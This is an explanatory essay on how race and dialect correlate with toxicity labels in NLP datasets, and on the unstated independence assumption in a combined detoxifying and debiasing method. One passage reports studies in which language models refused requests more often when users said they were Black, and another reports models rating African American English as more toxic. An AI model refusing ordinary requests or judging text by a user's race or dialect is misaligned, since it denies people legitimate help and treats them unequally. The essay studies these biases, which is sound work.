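# Correlated race and toxicity in text data, and the independence assumption in debiasing language models

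## What race, toxicity and independence mean in text data

Language models learn from large bodies of text that contain insults and stereotypes. Researchers try to limit the harm by detoxifying models, so that they produce toxic text less often, and by debiasing them, to reduce differences in how they treat or describe demographic groups, including races. In the text collections researchers use, race and toxicity are correlated. Methods that attempt both detoxifying and debiasing often assume instead that race and toxicity are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

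"I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary remark in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans. It means "I saw him yesterday", and AAE speakers hear no insult in it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran both versions through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that scores how rude or hateful a text is. Perspective scored the AAE sentence as 95% toxic and its equivalent as 6%. It had no information about who wrote either sentence, so race could have affected the scores only through vocabulary and grammar.

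### Author, dialect and group mentioned

"Race" in this research can mean the writer's race, the dialect of the text, or the group the text mentions. Papers switch between these senses, and a correlation with toxicity means something different in each.

The most obvious sense of race in text data is the author's race, which is also the hardest to get data on. Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* that race has no ground truth, because how people identify, how others see them and how they believe others see them can all differ. They reviewed 79 papers on race in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found that none of the three most common data sources captured self-identified race. One of the few corpora that does contains 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants, who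 reported their race together with their Twitter handle. When authors' race correlates with toxicity labels, either members of one group write more toxic text, or readers and classifiers more readily label their text toxic, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

Most studies therefore use dialect instead. The usual tool comes from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), who took 59.2 million tweets with location data, looked up the racial make-up of the census block group each tweet came from (an area of 600 to 3,000 people), and averaged the figures for each user. A statistical model then learned which words go with which demographics. For any tweet, it estimates what share of the words comes from the African American vocabulary, and researchers commonly count the tweet as AAE when that share passes 80%. As a check, Blodgett and colleagues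 tested 31 spellings that reflect known features of AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and found that 30 leaned towards the African American vocabulary.

That is decent evidence that the tool detects AAE, but it is still an inference from neighbourhoods. In a follow-up, *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) hesitate to call the resulting collections "AAE" because they are only text that correlates with demographics. Dialect also doesn't identify an author's race. Many African Americans do not use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some of its speakers are not African American. Sap and colleagues compared the tool's AAE probabilities with authors' self-reported race and found a correlation of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match, so findings about dialect apply only loosely to authors' race.

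A correlation between dialect and toxicity concerns forms of language. Blodgett and O'Connor give the example "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", where "den" means "then", "finna" marks something about to happen, and "af" is an online abbreviation that contains a swear word. The writer is complaining about a phone battery, so a reader who marked the sentence as toxic would be reacting to its wording. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they concede that testing this would require a deep understanding of the norms around profanity. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) go further in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, calling the view of African American English (AAE) as a more toxic variety a form of linguistic discrimination.

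The group a text mentions may not be the group its author belongs to. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" got a Perspective score of 32%, and the same sentence with "a French man" got 3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute such scores to the fact that words like "gay", "female" and "Muslim" are inoffensive in themselves but often appear in hateful statements about the people they name. Mentions of a minority would therefore correlate with toxicity even if every label were correct, because the group is the target of the abuse rather than its source. The classifier's mistake is to treat the mention as evidence of abuse.

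Recent language models also respond differently to a stated race than to dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was in AAE or Singapore English with no identity stated. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. Writing in dialect cut refusals to nearly zero, though the answers were also less sanitised. The dialect prompts were synthetic, with one fixed wording per dialect, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for real speakers. Still, the opposite effects suggest that a correction tuned to racial terms may not work for dialect.

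### Toxicity as a label and as a score

Researchers have no agreed definition of toxicity. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses "toxic speech" as an umbrella term covering hate speech, cyberbullying, sexism and obscenity. In practice, the working definition comes from the tool used to measure toxicity. For most of the past decade that tool was Perspective, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Annotators labelled comments, and Jigsaw trained a model to predict their labels.

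Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition of toxicity requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could apply the label when only one condition was met. They also question the second condition itself, because in one experiment, people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

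The score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses the model's confidence that a text is toxic, which Jigsaw normalised against an artificial mix of half toxic and half non-toxic text. A score of 0.95 does not mean that 95 readers in 100 would object, or that the text is extremely offensive. Researchers then pick a cut-off, often without reporting it, and count everything above it as toxic. The model scores only the text, without information about the speaker, the listener or the conversation, so a greeting between friends that includes a slur their community has reclaimed gets the same score as the same words from a hostile stranger.

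The toxicity scores have also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, and when other researchers rescored the same standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end after 31 December 2026.

In an equation or a table of results, "toxicity" nearly always means an annotator's label or a classifier's score. A correlation between race and that label or score does not establish how far race correlates with real hostility.

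### Why one formula covers race and toxicity

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which discrimination law or ordinary ethics forbids unequal treatment. Toxicity is not a protected attribute, because nobody is entitled to have toxic and polite text treated equally, and the purpose of detoxifying a model is to treat them differently.

Bias and toxicity also differ in that toxicity is a property of a single text, while bias is a difference between groups and shows up only across many texts. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 tweets in Standard American English through an open toxicity classifier, toxic-bert. The AAE tweets had a mean score of 0.279 and the others 0.148. The median AAE tweet scored only around 0.05, so a typical AAE tweet would not have revealed the gap. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and did not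 check, so some of the gap may reflect tweets that really were abusive. A text generator can also be toxic without being biased by this measure, if it insults every group at the same rate, or biased without being toxic, if it politely makes every doctor a man.

Debiasing methods nevertheless put race and toxicity into the same formula, because the formula needs only a text, usually written x, and an attribute of the text, a, that takes one of a few values. "AAE or not" and "toxic or not" are both such attributes. The clearest case is UDDIA, the method in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats bias and toxicity as relationships between the generated text and an attribute, and argues that one procedure can weaken both. In the formula, the two aims differ only in their target proportions,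 which are equal shares for the demographic groups and a share close to zero for toxic text.

### Measuring dependence in bits

The relationship that such a formula weakens is mutual information, and a small invented corpus is enough to define it. Suppose that half the texts are in AAE, and that annotators label 80% of those toxic but only 20% of the rest. Out of 100 texts:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
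|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an attribute b whose values have probabilities p(b), it is

H(b) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

and its unit is the bit. Someone who draws a text at random and knows nothing about it faces even odds that it is toxic, which is an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Someone who knows that the text is in AAE faces odds of 80 to 20, and the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. It is also 0.72 bits for a text that is not in AAE, where the odds are 20 to 80. Mutual information is the average drop:

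I(race; toxicity) = H(toxicity) − H(toxicity | race) = 1 − 0.72 ≈ 0.28 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the toxicity label also gives 0.28 bits of information about the dialect. It is zero exactly when the attributes are independent, and it shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens. With toxicity rates of 60% and 40%, it would be about 0.03 bits. The same definition applies when one variable is the text itself, so I(x;a) is how much reading the text x reduces uncertainty about the attribute a. UDDIA tries to minimise this quantity.

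Marginal independence means that I(race; toxicity) is zero over the whole dataset, which is clearly not true of the corpus in the table. Conditional independence means that one attribute gives no further information about the other once a third variable is known, and it can hold where marginal independence fails. Suppose the annotators labelled a text toxic whenever it contained a word from a fixed list, and that 80% of the AAE texts and 20% of the others contained such a word. This gives exactly the table above. The mutual information is 0.28 bits overall but zero once the presence of a listed word is known, because anyone who knows that already knows the label and learns nothing more about it from the dialect.

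Selecting texts can also create a dependence that the full corpus did not have. Suppose a corpus has 25 texts for each of the four combinations of dialect (AAE or non-AAE) and toxicity (toxic or non-toxic), so that dialect and toxicity are independent. If a researcher keeps only the texts that are in AAE, toxic, or both, every remaining non-AAE text is toxic, but only half of the remaining AAE texts are. Independence in the full corpus therefore does not imply independence within a subset, nor does independence within a subset imply independence in the full corpus.

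### Two fairness criteria

The standard fairness criteria for classifiers are independence statements of these two kinds, as set out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). Demographic parity requires a classifier's prediction to be independent of the protected attribute, so the classifier must flag the same share of texts in every group. Equalised odds requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute given the true label, so the share of toxic texts flagged must be the same in every group, as must the share of harmless texts flagged.

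*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds because demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the label correlates with the group. In the invented corpus, a classifier that reproduces every label flags 80% of the AAE texts and 20% of the others, which satisfies equalised odds but violates parity. Any classifier that satisfies parity, by flagging both groups at the same rate, must differ from the labels on at least 30 of the 100 texts.

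Hardt and colleagues count that against parity. Their running example is lending, where the label records whether a borrower defaulted, and they argue that a prediction that matches the real outcome can hardly be discriminatory. The argument is much weaker for toxicity, because the label is somebody's opinion of a text. If the annotators in the invented corpus mislabelled harmless AAE as abuse, a classifier that copies their labels perfectly still satisfies equalised odds, and some of the 30 disagreements that parity forces might correct the annotators' mistakes. Hardt and colleagues also acknowledge that criteria like theirs depend only on the joint statistics of group, label and prediction, and that different causal stories can produce identical statistics.

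### Independence as a norm and as a fact

Someone who says that race and toxicity are independent may be stating a norm, that race ought not to predict toxicity. This doesn't contradict someone who says they are not independent, if that person means that race predicts the toxicity labels in a particular corpus, which anyone can check by counting.

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) distinguish the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. They call the gap between the ideal and the actual world societal bias, and the gap between the actual world and the data statistical bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples and measurement errors. In text, an annotator who mistakes AAE for rudeness introduces a measurement error, which better labels would remove. But a faithful corpus will also contain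 real abuse that names Black people, and even careful relabelling won't remove the resulting correlation between these mentions and toxicity, because the injustice is in the world the corpus describes.

The norm that race and toxicity should be independent can be right even when the two are correlated in a corpus. Problems arise when a method assumes independence because of the norm but takes its numbers from the corpus. In the invented example, this means assuming zero bits where the data give 0.28. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote to the theorem behind their combined method, where they write that independence is "advocated" but is not found in corpora.

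## How labelled datasets and their annotators tie race to toxicity

Most of the evidence that toxicity labels depend on dialect comes from two collections of tweets. In 2017, Thomas Davidson and three co-authors released 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. In 2018, Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Neither collection records the writers' race or dialect, so later researchers used the Blodgett model to estimate each tweet's dialect and compared it with the label.

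Sap and colleagues found that the estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the Davidson corpus and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the Founta corpus. To check whether any single word was responsible, they recomputed the correlations for each word in the vocabulary, leaving out the tweets that contained it. Nearly all the correlations held. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta corpus, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing "n\*gga", a form of the n-word that many African Americans use without hostility.

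Label rates are easier to interpret than correlations. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured the share of tweets in each dialect that had any toxic label. They also looked at a corpus by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues, where the label is "harassment".

| Corpus | AAE tweets | Toxic label, AAE | Toxic label, other tweets |
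|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4,878 | 98% | 80% |
| Founta | 1,265 | 84% | 26% |
| Golbeck | 92 | 50% | 24% |

With only 92 AAE tweets, the Golbeck figure could easily be off by ten points. In the Davidson corpus, nearly all tweets are labelled toxic whatever the dialect, and only about 100 AAE tweets are labelled harmless, so a classifier has very few examples of ordinary AAE to learn from. The Founta corpus has by far the widest gap between dialects. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) provide a rough check in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They used a stricter cut-off for AAE and looked only at the test portions of the two larger corpora, where 97% of the AAE tweets in Davidson's and 71% in Founta's were labelled toxic.

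The rates in the table imply mutual information between dialect and label of about 0.037 bits in the Davidson corpus and only 0.015 bits in Founta's, although Founta's gap is three times as wide. Mutual information averages over all tweets, and AAE tweets make up about 20% of the Davidson corpus but 1.4% of the Founta corpus. It can therefore be close to zero even when a small group's tweets are labelled toxic much more often than other tweets.

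### How the dialect estimate can create or hide a correlation

All these figures depend on the model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets and census data. The model has separate vocabularies for African American, white, Hispanic and Asian residents, and it treats each word of a tweet as a draw from one of the four. It starts with a guess about the mix based on the author's neighbourhood, then revises that guess using the words in the tweet. A tweet without any AAE vocabulary can therefore get a low AAE score even if its author lives in a mostly Black area.

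Some of the categories match demographics better than others. In early trials with only two categories, African American and everything else, Spanish words ended up in the African American vocabulary. With four categories, Spanish and other foreign words went into the Asian one. Users' share of "Asian" vocabulary correlated at only 0.29 with the share of Asian residents where they lived, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories. Blodgett and colleagues concluded that the Asian category is partly a catch-all. Toxicity researchers mostly use only the African American and white categories.

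Researchers also use different criteria to identify AAE. Halevy and colleagues lowered the usual probability threshold from 80% to 60% because they had so few AAE tweets, and saw similar patterns in their classifiers when they repeated the analysis at 80%. Zhou and colleagues used either the probability itself or the most likely dialect.

A higher threshold doesn't guarantee purer AAE. Blodgett and colleagues searched for three grammatical constructions of AAE, such as the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", and found them most often in tweets with scores between 70% and 80%, and less often above that. Tweets in the top tenth of the scale are also shorter, averaging 7.1 words against 9.4 overall, so a few distinctive words may be enough to put a tweet there.

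Some of those words are swear words, such as "bxtch" and "axx", which Blodgett and colleagues list among the spellings most typical of the African American vocabulary. A single swear word can make a short tweet score as AAE and also get it labelled "offensive", even if its author doesn't speak AAE. This would create a correlation between dialect and toxicity.

Errors unrelated to swearing would instead make a correlation look weaker. If a dialect model misclassified a random fifth of each group in the previous section's invented corpus, the measured toxicity rates would be 68% and 32% rather than 80% and 20%, and the mutual information would drop from 0.28 bits to about 0.10.

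Tweets from people who reported their own race offer a partial check on which kind of error dominates. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson corpus and ran it on two other collections of tweets. In the collection sorted by estimated dialect, the classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 39% for AAE tweets and 19% for white-aligned tweets. In the collection with self-reported race, the averages were 20% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. The second gap is smaller, as one would expect if many African Americans tweet without using AAE. But a gap remains, so the dialect model's mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

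Some newer studies have people check the text. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators first state whether they identify as AAE speakers, then label each tweet as natural-sounding AAE, mixed, or unnatural. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) supplements Blodgett's tweets with interviews, lyrics by African American artists, and posts by users whom a Reddit forum had verified as African American. But Blodgett's labels are still used. Ghimire took both sets of tweets for his 2025 test from Blodgett's collection, at the usual 80% threshold.

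### From labels to trained classifiers

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, studied five Twitter datasets: the three above and two by Zeerak Waseem, one of them with Dirk Hovy. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and applied it to two groups of new tweets, rather than counting labels. The 1.1 million tweets they call black-aligned came from users whose vocabulary was at least 80% African American by Blodgett's model, and the 14.5 million they call white-aligned came from users whose vocabulary was at least 80% white.

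In nine of the eleven comparisons, the classifiers put black-aligned tweets in the negative category significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the Founta corpus marked 17.8% of black-aligned tweets as abusive, against 8.0% of white-aligned tweets. With Golbeck's data the gap was much smaller, 3.2% against 2.3%. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism in the Waseem and Hovy data, where the classifier marked 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racist.

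In the Davidson corpus, annotators labelled 4% of AAE tweets and 6% of other tweets as hate speech. Yet the classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on it marked 4.9% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 1.9% of white-aligned ones, a difference that the labels alone would not have predicted. A likely reason is that the corpus consists of tweets with words from a list of hate terms, so its non-AAE tweets contain far more slurs than ordinary tweets by white users do.

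Sap and colleagues also report that, on the same corpus, their classifier wrongly marked 46% of harmless AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of harmless white-aligned tweets. But the test set contained few harmless AAE tweets. Xia and colleagues, who divided the corpus in the same way, counted 49.

Davidson and colleagues caution that other classifiers might reduce the disparities or make them worse. The link to text generators is weaker, since they don't learn from these labels unless someone uses the labels to filter the training text or steer the output. A correlation in a labelled dataset is a good reason to test the models trained on it, but it isn't enough to predict their behaviour.

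### Keyword sampling

A correlation between race and toxicity labels can come from the way researchers collected the texts, from annotators who misread them, from abuse that names a group, or from real differences in the words people use. One corpus can have several of these causes, and they need different remedies.

Researchers search for keywords because abuse is rare. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse, so annotators labelling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The Davidson corpus therefore started with a search for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. According to Davidson and colleagues, some terms associated with AAE were more common on Twitter than the other terms, and the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets. A harmless AAE tweet could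 enter the corpus only if it contained a listed term, and annotators might find such a tweet offensive.

The search also produced correlations unrelated to race. Hatebase includes "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", which are usually harmless, and most of the tweets found by searching for these words were harmless too. As a result, when Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the corpus, these words made it less likely to label a tweet as hate speech.

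Founta and colleagues began with random tweets and then added negative ones containing Hatebase terms. This may be why the gap in toxicity between dialects is so wide in their corpus. If AAE tweets came mostly from the added tweets and other tweets mostly from the random sample, the two groups would differ in toxicity even if every label were correct.

Relabelling cannot fix this, because the harmless AAE tweets are missing from the corpus, so different tweets have to be collected. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, started from a large random sample collected without keywords. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, kept every tweet that any model scored above a threshold, and drew tweets from this pool at random for annotation. Annotators found 14.1% of them hateful, a higher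 share than in several keyword-based datasets, and the selection covered a wider range of hate. However, the older datasets included Davidson's and Golbeck's, so the models may have given AAE tweets high scores for the same bad reasons as before. Rahman and colleagues also simulated a method that avoids this, in which a classifier starts from a few example texts and learns from each new batch of labels. It found about 80% of the hateful tweets for half the annotation cost.

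### Annotators' readings

Sap and colleagues tested directly whether annotators misread AAE. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta corpora and asked crowdworkers whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. A control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For "offensive to anyone", AAE tweets averaged 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in each of the other two groups. For "offensive to you", only the note about race made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

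All three groups labelled the same tweets, so the labels depend partly on what annotators know about the author. It is less clear that the extra information corrected a misreading, because the instructions for both informed groups also explained that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, and showed example sentences with the expected answers. Workers may just have followed these instructions. Sap and colleagues add that people who don't want to seem prejudiced might answer differently when race is mentioned.

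In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked which annotators see toxicity in AAE. They had 641 people rate 15 posts, including five in AAE without swear words and five that were anti-Black, and then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People with higher scores on it were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The scores were not significantly linked to rating these posts as offensive.

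In a second study for the same paper, 173 people rated 571 posts, of which 270 were in AAE and some contained swear words. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and these ratings was just short of statistical significance.

Annotators' racist beliefs mattered far more for the anti-Black posts, where they correlated at −0.57 with ratings of racism. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports both effects without their sizes, though the failure to recognise abuse of Black people is much larger. This failure also counteracts the other correlations in this section, because it removes toxic labels from text that mentions Black people.

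Hiring more Black annotators would not obviously improve the labelling of AAE. Black and white annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which was not specifically about AAE, Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than every other racial group did. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more than race. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta corpus were in Venezuela, and question whether all of them understood English well enough. If misreading is the problem, the remedy is to have people who know AAE relabel the same tweets, with some information about the context.

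Language models used as annotators show a similar bias. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both Standard American English and AAE, using grammatical features such as double negatives and a dropped "is" for the AAE versions, and asked 19 models whether each message was toxic. Eighteen of the models answered yes more often for the AAE versions, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were also more likely to detect anger in the AAE versions. The two versions of each message had the same content, so differences in content cannot explain these results. However, 20 constructed pairs are a small sample, and real speakers might write the messages differently. Törnberg warns that the usual safeguard, comparing a model's labels with a small set of human ones, is unlikely to expose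 such a bias.

### Abuse that names a group

When the correlation comes from real abuse, the labels are correct and should stay as they are. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) checked how often 51 identity terms appeared in toxic comments, using 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 10% of all comments were toxic, so roughly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier trained on this dataset gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

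The pattern was much weaker for race. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so about 11% of comments containing the word were toxic, barely above average. The share for "white" was slightly higher. Word counts are crude here because "black" is also a colour, and its harmless uses could mask abuse of Black people. For a later test set, described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers marked which identities each comment referred to, which avoids this confusion.

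Dixon and colleagues weakened the correlation by adding harmless text that mentions the same groups, which the data lacked. Relabelling abusive comments would also have weakened it, but would have taught a classifier to overlook abuse. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, adding enough for each term that the share of toxic texts among those containing it matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short. They had 1,000 of the added passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless.

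### Differences in word use

Some words that appear in abuse are more common in AAE. In the tweets that Davidson and colleagues used for testing, "n\*gga" occurred in 2.25% of black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. To find out how much such words contributed, they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of them. Among tweets with "n\*gga", the classifier trained on the Davidson corpus flagged about 99% of both groups as either hate speech or offensive, so flagging was nearly independent of dialect given the word. It labelled the white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often. Among tweets with "bitch", a gap remained, and the classifier trained on the Founta corpus marked 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech.

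The two words can explain only a small part of the overall disparity. The Davidson classifier flagged about 22% of all black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, this would account for at most 3.5 points of that 14-point gap. Davidson and colleagues expect other keywords and harmless features of AAE to explain some of the rest. They cannot rule out a real difference in how much abuse the two groups of tweets contain, because doing so would require reliable labels for both race and abuse.

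*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring methods on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of spoken interviews. It controlled for grammar, types of words and meaning to try to separate AAE expressions from other differences between texts. Most of the methods still showed a bias. The interviews are useful here because nobody selected them by searching for hate terms.

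A better sample would still contain these differences in word use, since they are part of how people write. The remedy is to label how a word is used in each text. HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Sabadin and colleagues discuss, does this with pairs of sentences that use the same slur, once as an insult and once as a term of affection. The four classifiers that its creators tested in 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses.

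Even careful labelling of this kind may require information that isn't in the text. Waseem and co-authors argued in 2018 that researchers should never treat "n\*gga" as offensive, because it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues agree that African Americans should not be penalised for using it, but ask what a moderator should do when a white user says it to a Black user.

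## What the independence assumption leaves out of the mathematics

UDDIA changes a language model's output as the model writes. Before each new token (a word or part of a word), it can adjust a small set of the model's parameters to lower a single loss covering gender, race and toxicity. Yang and colleagues calculate this loss by adding one loss per attribute. The sum is exact only under conditions that race and toxicity do not meet in the usual corpora, and a few lines of algebra give the size and direction of the error.

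### The loss for one attribute

For a single attribute a, the loss is

L(a) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ p(a|x) log₂ [p(a|x) / p(a)].

Here x is the next token, p(x) is the probability the language model gives it, and p(a|x) is a classifier's estimate of the attribute from that token. The user chooses the target proportions p(a), which are equal for demographic groups and near zero for toxic text. The inner sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty for each token grows as the classifier's estimate moves away from the target. Another term in the loss accounts for the words already written.

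Yang and colleagues present L(a) as the mutual information between text and attribute. That is exact only when the target matches the actual proportions in the generated text. In general,

L(a) = I(x;a) + D(actual proportions ‖ target proportions),

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper does not split the loss this way, but for toxicity the second part is essential. A model that wrote nothing but insults would have zero mutual information between text and toxicity, because every text would be toxic and reading one would tell nobody anything new. With a target of 1% toxic text, D for such a model would be log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Minimising mutual information alone would make toxicity unpredictable from the text, which isn't the same as making it rare.

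### Adding up the losses

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the loss to several attributes. It supposes that "each a_k is independent" and concludes that

I(x; a₁, …, a_K) = I(x;a₁) + … + I(x;a_K).

If the attributes are independent, UDDIA can calculate each one's loss separately and minimise the total. In a footnote to the theorem, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an ideal, not a fact about corpora. In an appendix, they give race and toxicity as an example of attributes that may be correlated in datasets, and outline a remedy that they leave to future work.

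Debiasing methods still usually use a separate loss for each attribute, and not only for text. In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) review methods for models that handle both text and images, and find that these methods typically set one fairness objective per attribute. The researchers argue that the objectives interfere with each other as attributes are added, and propose removing a single bias representation that all the attributes share.

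### The exact expression for two attributes

Let a be dialect and b toxicity. The derivation starts from the chain rule for mutual information, which *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) derives from the corresponding rule for entropy. What a text reveals about both attributes is what it reveals about dialect, plus what it reveals about toxicity to someone who already knows the dialect:

I(x;a,b) = I(x;a) + I(x;b|a).

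The last term is a drop in uncertainty about toxicity, with the dialect known throughout:

I(x;b|a) = H(b|a) − H(b|a,x).

Both entropies on the right can be rewritten. Learning the dialect lowers the uncertainty about toxicity by I(a;b), so

H(b|a) = H(b) − I(a;b).

For someone who has already read the text, learning the dialect lowers the remaining uncertainty by I(a;b|x), so

H(b|a,x) = H(b|x) − I(a;b|x).

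Subtracting the second line from the first, and using I(x;b) = H(b) − H(b|x), gives

I(x;b|a) = I(x;b) − I(a;b) + I(a;b|x),

and therefore

**I(x;a,b) = I(x;a) + I(x;b) − I(a;b) + I(a;b|x).**

For any two attributes and any text, UDDIA's sum, I(x;a) + I(x;b), exceeds the true joint information by I(a;b) − I(a;b|x), which information theorists call co-information. When this is positive, the text gives some of the same information about both attributes, and the sum counts it twice. When it is negative, the sum misses information that the text gives about the combination of attributes but not about either one alone.

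The same formula works for more than two attributes, with I(a;b) replaced by the total correlation, the sum of the attributes' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Molina and Loiseau (2022) use this version in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, with a classifier's prediction in place of the text.

### The assumption that the theorem does not name

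The proof of Theorem 1 begins, correctly, with

I(x;a,b) = H(a,b) − H(a,b|x).

The proof then replaces H(a,b) with H(a) + H(b), which marginal independence allows, and expands H(a,b|x) into H(a|x) + H(b|x,a), which is always valid. The next line gives the result as the sum of the separate mutual informations. That step requires replacing H(b|x,a) with H(b|x), which assumes that someone who has read the text learns nothing more about toxicity from being told the dialect. This assumption is conditional independence given the text. It does not follow from marginal independence, and the paper neither states it nor argues for it.

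If the attributes are marginally independent but not independent given the text, the sum is too low by I(a;b|x). If they are independent given the text but correlated overall, the sum is too high by I(a;b). Molina and Loiseau name both conditions in a similar result about fairness measures and say that real data will almost never satisfy them.

The sum can also be right when neither condition holds, because the two errors can cancel. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives this as a reason not to treat zero co-information as a sign that the variables don't interact. In the simplest case, the text reveals nothing about dialect or toxicity. The two are then exactly as correlated given the text as they were without it, and both the sum and the joint information are zero.

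### A harmless word that reveals only dialect

In the invented corpus from the first section, half the texts are in AAE, and annotators label 80% of those and 20% of the rest as toxic. Suppose that every AAE text contains "finna" and every other text contains "gonna", neither of which is offensive, and let x be whichever of the two words a text contains.

The word settles the dialect, so I(x;a) is 1 bit. Through the dialect it also changes the odds of a toxic label, from even to 80/20 or 20/80, so I(x;b) is 0.28 bits. UDDIA's sum is 1.28 bits. But x has only two equally common values and cannot carry more than 1 bit of information about anything. The exact expression gives

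1 + 0.28 − 0.28 + 0 = 1 bit.

The conditional term is zero here because the word determines the dialect. The sum is 0.28 bits too large because it counts the correlation between dialect and toxicity in the corpus twice, once as information about dialect and again as information about toxicity.

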